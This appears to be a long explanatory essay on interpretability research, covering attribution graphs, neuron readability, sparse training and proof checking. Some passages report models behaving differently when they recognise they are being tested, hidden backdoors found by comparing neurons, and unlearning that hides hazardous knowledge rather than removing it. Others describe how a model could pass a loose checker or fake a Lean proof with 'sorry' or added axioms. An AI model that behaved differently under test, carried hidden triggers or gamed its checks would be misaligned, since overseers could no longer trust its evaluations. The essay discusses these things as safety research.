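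Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model's replacement only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so that easy cases wouldn't inflate the score. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of these cases.

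A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it.

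From the local version, a program draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s*, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. If *s* has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of *t*. All the edges into *t* add up to the number that ψ compares with the threshold, so on this prompt the graph accounts for the whole input.

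Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program removes those with little influence on the output. For one made-up acronym, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and then 27 made it easier to read but lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that the graph includes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

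Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers labelled the features in the graph and grouped related ones by hand. The "Dallas" group strengthened a "Texas" group, and features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" group and the capital-names group both strengthened features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that produced part of the effect without the two steps.

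This account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

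The researchers ran a sharper test by swapping features. They replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the corresponding "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places other than US states, they sometimes had to activate the substituted features more strongly.

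Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results. However, some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

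Replacing the model's Texas features with California features changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is hard to explain if the model only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The result shows that the state features can control the answer. It doesn't measure how much the model ordinarily relies on them and how much on the memorised link, since a strong enough change to the features could override that link.

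### How much of the model the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention, which the method takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Inactive features can also matter, but the graph leaves them out by default. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so an explanation of an invented answer may depend on why these features were inactive.

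Error terms caused the most worrying failure. One prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, asked for malware, and the model refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, as are many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

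Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of changing a feature. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the real model, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

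The method comes closest to a general account when the model does addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another. The first path narrows the sum to around 92. On the second, a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92.

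Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers could record every feature's activity on all of them. The same kinds of features connected in similar ways across all the sums. The complete record also exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. Based on examples of text, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

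By the four standards, an attribution graph is a partial local explanation. A run trace is more complete but much harder to understand. The addition study provides part of a global explanation for one narrow task, but the connections between features were mostly hard to interpret outside such tasks. The method gives no guarantee over all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might compute something different from the model on unfamiliar text.

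### Objections from random networks, simple baselines and rival circuits

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by whether people or language models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature from examples, then tried to tell from the description whether the marked words in other texts had activated the feature.

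In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, scores fell almost to chance. Random networks probably scored well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time. The dictionary can therefore contain a feature for "refund", and the description "the word refund" is correct, although it reveals nothing about learning.

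Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should. In random models, most still responded to only one word or a few. The study is a strong objection to using average description scores as proof that researchers have found a model's learned concepts. It is a much weaker objection to the Dallas experiment, because a network with random weights contains no information about capitals, so no swap could make it answer "Sacramento" for the right reason.

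Another objection is that sparse autoencoders may be less useful than simpler tools. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept, such as baseball, even when the question is about something else. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the original instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed activations.

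Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the autoencoders scored too low on the test because their features were poorly labelled. They matched each tag that users put on Stack Exchange posts to features that were active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They also dropped features with little direct effect on the output and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining feature. With these changes, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute, but still worse than prompting.

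Part of this improvement may come from the choice of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some features steer well. The dictionary also may not contain the particular concept a user needs.

Christopher Potts, who helped to create AxBench, doesn't think such results discredit interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he describes rapid technical progress and a fast-growing number of successes in a field that still faces scepticism and dismissal. His view is compatible with those results because sparse autoencoders are only one of the field's tools. Steering also tests explanation only indirectly, since a prompt can make a model mention baseball without revealing anything about how the model represents it.

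The deepest objection is that a behaviour may have several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm fitted different parts of the network.

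One circuit can have two interpretations that both predict every activation correctly. For example, a neuron might be on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the neuron computes "and". If "off" means true, it computes "or", because it is off whenever at least one input is off.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change it. That seems right for the neuron, since the two descriptions always predict the same behaviour. It is less reassuring for a language model, because two circuits may produce the same outputs on all the test prompts but different outputs on the prompt that triggers a hidden fault.

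### Concepts that a model could put into words

The most substantial new evidence of 2026 comes from a method without a trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to output a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

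where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the stream at the last layer and the same or a later position. The result is a table of how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ changes each number at the end. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that it captures a general tendency and not the details of one text. To examine an activation, they multiply it by this table and then by the model's usual output weights. This gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

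Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. This resembles the Texas swap, but the researchers also tested how often it works on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements. The swap produced the answer that fit the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

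Swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate concept before the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active. Together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect. In a test on 90 two-step questions, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part that the lens can show and a remainder. Swapping the visible part, which held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder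 did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers kept the visible part fixed.

These figures suggest that a small, readable part of the activations carries much of a model's reasoning, which is good news for anyone who wants to follow it. They also make the earlier measures of success harder to trust. If a tenth of the variance can decide an answer, the variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, up to 35 percent in Claude 3 Sonnet, might contain something decisive too.

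The lens is useful in safety testing. In some tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which were signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Removing these signs sometimes exposed harmful behaviour, as also happened in Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, the lens's output is largely unreadable in the first third of the network, and in its basic form the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A bigger limit is that much of a model's work doesn't go through the part the lens can show. Anthropic notes that fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on that part. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor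 Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model had to continue a text and break each line at the right width. It did this well, so it must have kept track of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the researchers asked for the line length or for something that depended on it. A harmful habit learned as thoroughly as line-breaking might also leave no words in the lens.

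## Reading the network's own neurons

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a trained dictionary, but it still translates activations into another form before anyone reads them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can mostly skip this translation because the neurons of current models are readable as they are. If he is right, the variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct would matter much less, because researchers wouldn't need to reconstruct the activations.

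Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons. Anthropic concluded the same year that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The company stands to gain if customers believe that networks are readable. Cammarata calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

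### Cats, cars and the letter V

The cat and car neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata had seen its grid of example images hundreds of times before he asked what single feature they might share. He realised that a cat's face and the front of a car both have a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

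An inventive person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a shared theme is worth little until it predicts new cases. The description "V-shape" seems to do that. It covers flames and pool tables, which nobody would have guessed from the old description, and it should exclude images like a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons of this type in InceptionV1, each of which responds to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. When he can't interpret a neuron, he tries to describe it without naming any group of objects.

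*Zoom In* also introduced superposition, using a circuit in which a car detector passed its output to several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, where a later layer could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

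Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy". It later also responded to the abbreviation "diy" and finally to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those two letters together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated triggers. In another model, he found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

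Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing some of a neuron's meanings doesn't help a researcher find the others. It does help under recursive generalization, because each meaning grew out of a neighbouring one and the researcher can look for the rest among similar concepts.

They also differ about what happens when a network is short of space, and Cammarata tested this. People could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that the small ones would pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead,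 a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had several neurons, each for a particular kind.

This experiment is the essay's best evidence, because the result could have contradicted its claim. But the experiment used a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A language model has to store far more concepts, most of them rare, and superposition works best with rare concepts.

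### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in many current language models combine two sums, where the older kind used one:

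*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the stream, and *g* and *u* are two lists of input weights. SiLU acts as a gate because it returns roughly its input when that input is large and positive, and almost nothing when it is very negative. If the gate's sum is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other sum is 2 and about −5.7 when the other sum is −2. If the gate's sum is −3, either activation shrinks to about 0.3 in size. The layer always multiplies the activation by the same output weights, so the two poles push the stream in opposite directions. An auditor who counts poles can therefore record two clean units for a neuron whose positive and negative sides respond to unrelated things.

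That is one reason not to compare the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent from 2023. The blogger thezvi also warns against this comparison in *I Can See Everything*. The two figures come from different models and tests. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. A neuron passed only if the predictions followed its real activations closely enough. The new audit counts the jobs that a pole has, and Cammarata acknowledges that the count depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what she regards as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

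Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. One tool attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it examined only the text before each activation, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

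GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model in the 2023 project, allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to it with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the rise from 1.7 percent. The model's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole rise must come from better tools and a different standard. We can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

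Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron is a good test of this disagreement. A neuron's history can explain why two triggers share it, but an observer can't tell from that history which trigger is present. Similarly, a linguist can explain that the machine called a crane was named after the bird because of the bird's long neck, but a reader who sees the word "crane" still has to work out which one it means.

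Cammarata would treat such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, and he cares more about why those meanings share a neuron than about how many there are. That seems the right priority for studying how networks learn, but the number of meanings matters a great deal to an engineer who wants an alarm to go off whenever a certain neuron is active.

Reactions varied widely. Dean Ball, who had earlier inferred that networks might have to be less powerful to be more interpretable, wrote that the publication "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". One observer quoted by thezvi noticed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine.

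### What the companion paper tested

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the technical evidence. The team also works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

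The researchers first tested how much of the activity in these experts matters. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's average loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss was originally 2, for example, this rise would lower the typical probability the model gives the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. So on ordinary text, most of the activity for a given token has little effect, and a researcher who wants to explain an answer can start with the strong activations. These differ from token to token, so engineers couldn't simply delete 92.2 percent of the neurons.

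An average can hide rare failures. If the procedure made the correct token 22,000 times less likely at one position in a thousand, the average loss would rise by only 0.01, or half of one percent. That position could be where the model starts to refuse or comply with a dangerous request. The test also does not measure whether a person can understand the activations that remain.

Earlier work gives the finding some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, without the need to train a second network. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

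Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into groups that they call modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others. Modes define a neuron's job better than a theme that someone notices in example texts, because they depend on how the network itself produces and uses the activation. But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, and a rare mode counts for little in the overall results, however much it matters when it occurs. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

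In the last part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as crude as "place names in the American West" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, though it would not separate them from passages about Utah. Heap and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since features from networks with random weights did about as well in a similar test as those from trained networks.

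The figure would also be lower in practice if the neuron were rarely active. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates it, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 49,950. Fewer than 2 percent of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

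In a more demanding simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions when the neuron was strongly active. Compared with switching the neuron off, this recovered 73 percent of the loss that the best possible replacement could recover. As a hypothetical example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best replacement could recover 0.08, the predictions would recover about 0.058. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations contribute, because a description that only sounded plausible would not achieve this.

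But 73 percent leaves a large remainder even for one neuron. Someone who replaced thousands of neurons at once would have to find out whether the errors cancel or add up. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs failed on this problem, even in a far smaller network.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts, and these activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that drives the neurons, but they could still miss a second trigger.

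### What a neuron adds to the output

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published later in November, examined neurons' fixed output weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to identify the words these weights promote. They found a neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that promotes "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

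The neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of input, hackers and evangelists, but it pushes the output towards one concept. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone tracing how an answer came about, because each step tends to push towards a single recognisable concept. It helps less with predicting which inputs will activate the neuron, since one would have to think of both kinds.

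The researchers also answered two older objections to reading neurons. The first was that the same concept seems to take different forms in different layers, so people would need a new vocabulary for each layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher can therefore recognise the concepts involved, although she can't point to a single place where the model stores the fact.

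The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading the passages that most activate each neuron, its description and the words it promotes. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An engineer who already has labelled examples of a harm will probably do better with a classifier, which she can use without understanding how it works.

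Neurons stood out more as a way to find out what extra training had done to a model. The researchers compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The retrained models had known faults, such as a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. However, the method needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and a fault from the original training would be in both versions.

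They also studied models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A tester who only asked questions might conclude that such a model contained no dangerous knowledge. This is one of the clearer cases in which looking inside a network revealed something that its answers did not, and it didn't require a complete explanation of the network.

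### How many neurons one token needs

The strongest quantitative challenge to the essay came at the end of November from a pseudonymous group. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. The group measured how many neurons 23 other models or variants had to keep for each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. These models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense models, which have no separate experts.

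In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
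| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Suppose researchers had described every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model and 99.9 percent of the descriptions were right, which is far better than anyone has claimed. On a typical token, about 286 of the 286,000 neurons would still have a wrong description. If only 90 percent were right, the number would be about 28,600. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without a break to get through one token.

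The group also questioned the 7.8 percent figure for Goodfire's own model. Each layer of that model has a shared expert that is active on every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

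Neurons in experts may look so selective partly because the router sends each expert a limited range of tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tried this on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

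These figures come from the group's first post on the forum LessWrong and need confirmation, but the models are open, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the tests. The measurements address only the part of Cammarata's claim about how many neurons a model needs. The group plans to test next how many neurons have one job. Explaining one aspect of an answer doesn't require all 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 to control subject-verb agreement. The larger number matters to someone who wants to account for everything that affects the token, as the definition of a complete explanation requires.

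Cammarata thinks the size of the task helps. Larger networks have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as each solved clue in a crossword limits the rest. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people worry about. On this view, "deception" is a rough label for many smaller mechanisms that nobody will recognise without understanding the network around them. He suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

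A list of neurons has a known length, which is a large advantage over a dictionary of features. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. At ten words each, a person could read all the descriptions in 37 days without a break, compared with 76 years for a billion features. The list would also be complete, whereas Olah worried that dictionaries might always miss the rarest features. But a model seems to contain information about many more than 1.3 million things. If it has no neuron for a particular coffee shop, its information about the shop must lie in some combination of neurons, and then a list of neurons is not a list of the information in the model.

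### Meanings in combination

Nanda's deeper concern is also about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might help carry out a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. In this deliberately absurd example, neither neuron's description would give anyone a reason to examine the pair. A network with 286,000 neurons has about 41 billion pairs, and groups of three add many more combinations.

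Cammarata's account of the car and dog neurons suggests a way to avoid checking every pair of neurons. A combination can affect the output only if a later component of the network uses it, so a researcher could look for those components and ignore the billions of pairs that none of them use. This works well when the component is another neuron with a clear function, but less well when it is an attention head, because descriptions of neurons cover only the MLP half of each layer, and attention caused many of the failures in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

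The tests have also relied mostly on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of Elhage and colleagues' original reasons for the field was to find harmful behaviours that users and developers don't expect. Such behaviours may appear only in situations unlike the training data. A description that agents wrote and judges checked on common passages could be accurate on all of them but wrong on an unusual prompt that triggers harmful behaviour. Tigges and colleagues' agents also wrote synthetic texts that go beyond the corpus, but they based them on the same descriptions, so these texts are unlikely to reveal a trigger that the descriptions leave out.

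### Training networks to have readable circuits

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable as a side effect of better engineering, whereas Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI pursued readability directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so a researcher can follow each one.

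The team wrote 20 simple tasks that require a choice between two tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance on the task, and then examined what was left. People can follow the remaining computation from input to output without gaps. In the first layer, one neuron detected any quotation mark and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text, where it determined the answer.

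Such an explanation can also predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close either one list or two nested lists. The circuit estimated the depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. When they tried a long list, the model made that error. Trial and error might have exposed the same weakness, but the researchers knew from the circuit which inputs to test.

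The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Forcing more weights to zero made the circuits simpler and the models less capable, although making a model larger improved the trade-off. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they left much of the computation unexplained even in their small models.

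They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. During training, they added linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's at each layer, so that a researcher can change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. Early results were promising for simple tasks, but the approach requires the translation that Cammarata hopes to avoid, and it is unclear what that translation loses.

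## Checking answers with proof checkers, solvers and rules

Checking an answer can be far easier than explaining how a model found it. If a model factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, a calculator can confirm the product even if nobody can read the model's method in its weights. People who doubt that networks will ever become transparent want to base safety on such checks.

A specification states exactly which answers *y* are acceptable for a question *x*. A checker *C* is sound for that specification if

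*C*(*x*, *y*) = "accept" only when *y* meets the specification for *x*

If a system releases only the answers that the checker *C* accepts, every answer it releases meets the specification. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even for a network with random weights or one that has learned to deceive its users.

The argument requires a correct checker and an exact specification, and the specification is easy to get wrong. For factoring, the specification might require only whole numbers that multiply to *x*, because its author forgot to require factors greater than 1. A model could then pass every time by answering 1 × *x*, such as 1 × 8,051, even though the checker applies the specification correctly.

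Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a checker will accept correct answers. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Real checkers accept some correct answers, but often reject others or fail to reach a decision on them.

### Formal proofs and Lean's kernel

Mathematics suits this approach best, because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert reader can supply, while a formal proof spells out every step in a language a computer can check. Lean is the most prominent such language.

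Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a few logical rules. Given "if *n* is even, *n*² is even" and "6 is even", the kernel accepts "6² is even" but rejects "7² is even". Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the kernel and the axioms (the assumptions a proof starts from), but not the proof's author.

A file can compile in Lean without an error and still not prove the intended theorem. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing argument, and a model could also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion or change a definition to make the theorem easier. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many newcomers may not know these pitfalls, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and comparing each finished proof against them. Similarly, in Lean's own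 benchmark, people review the problem statements and a program called comparator verifies the solutions.

Google DeepMind trained a system called AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. The researchers automatically translated 80 million statements into Lean, and AlphaProof learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards (Nature Asia, 2025). Because Lean checked every attempt, AlphaProof could not earn a reward for an argument that merely sounded convincing.

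Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. They found no proof for the other two. Contestants get nine hours, while Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as needing "several days of computation". People had also translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, so the result didn't test whether a machine could state them correctly.

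### Which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a formal proof

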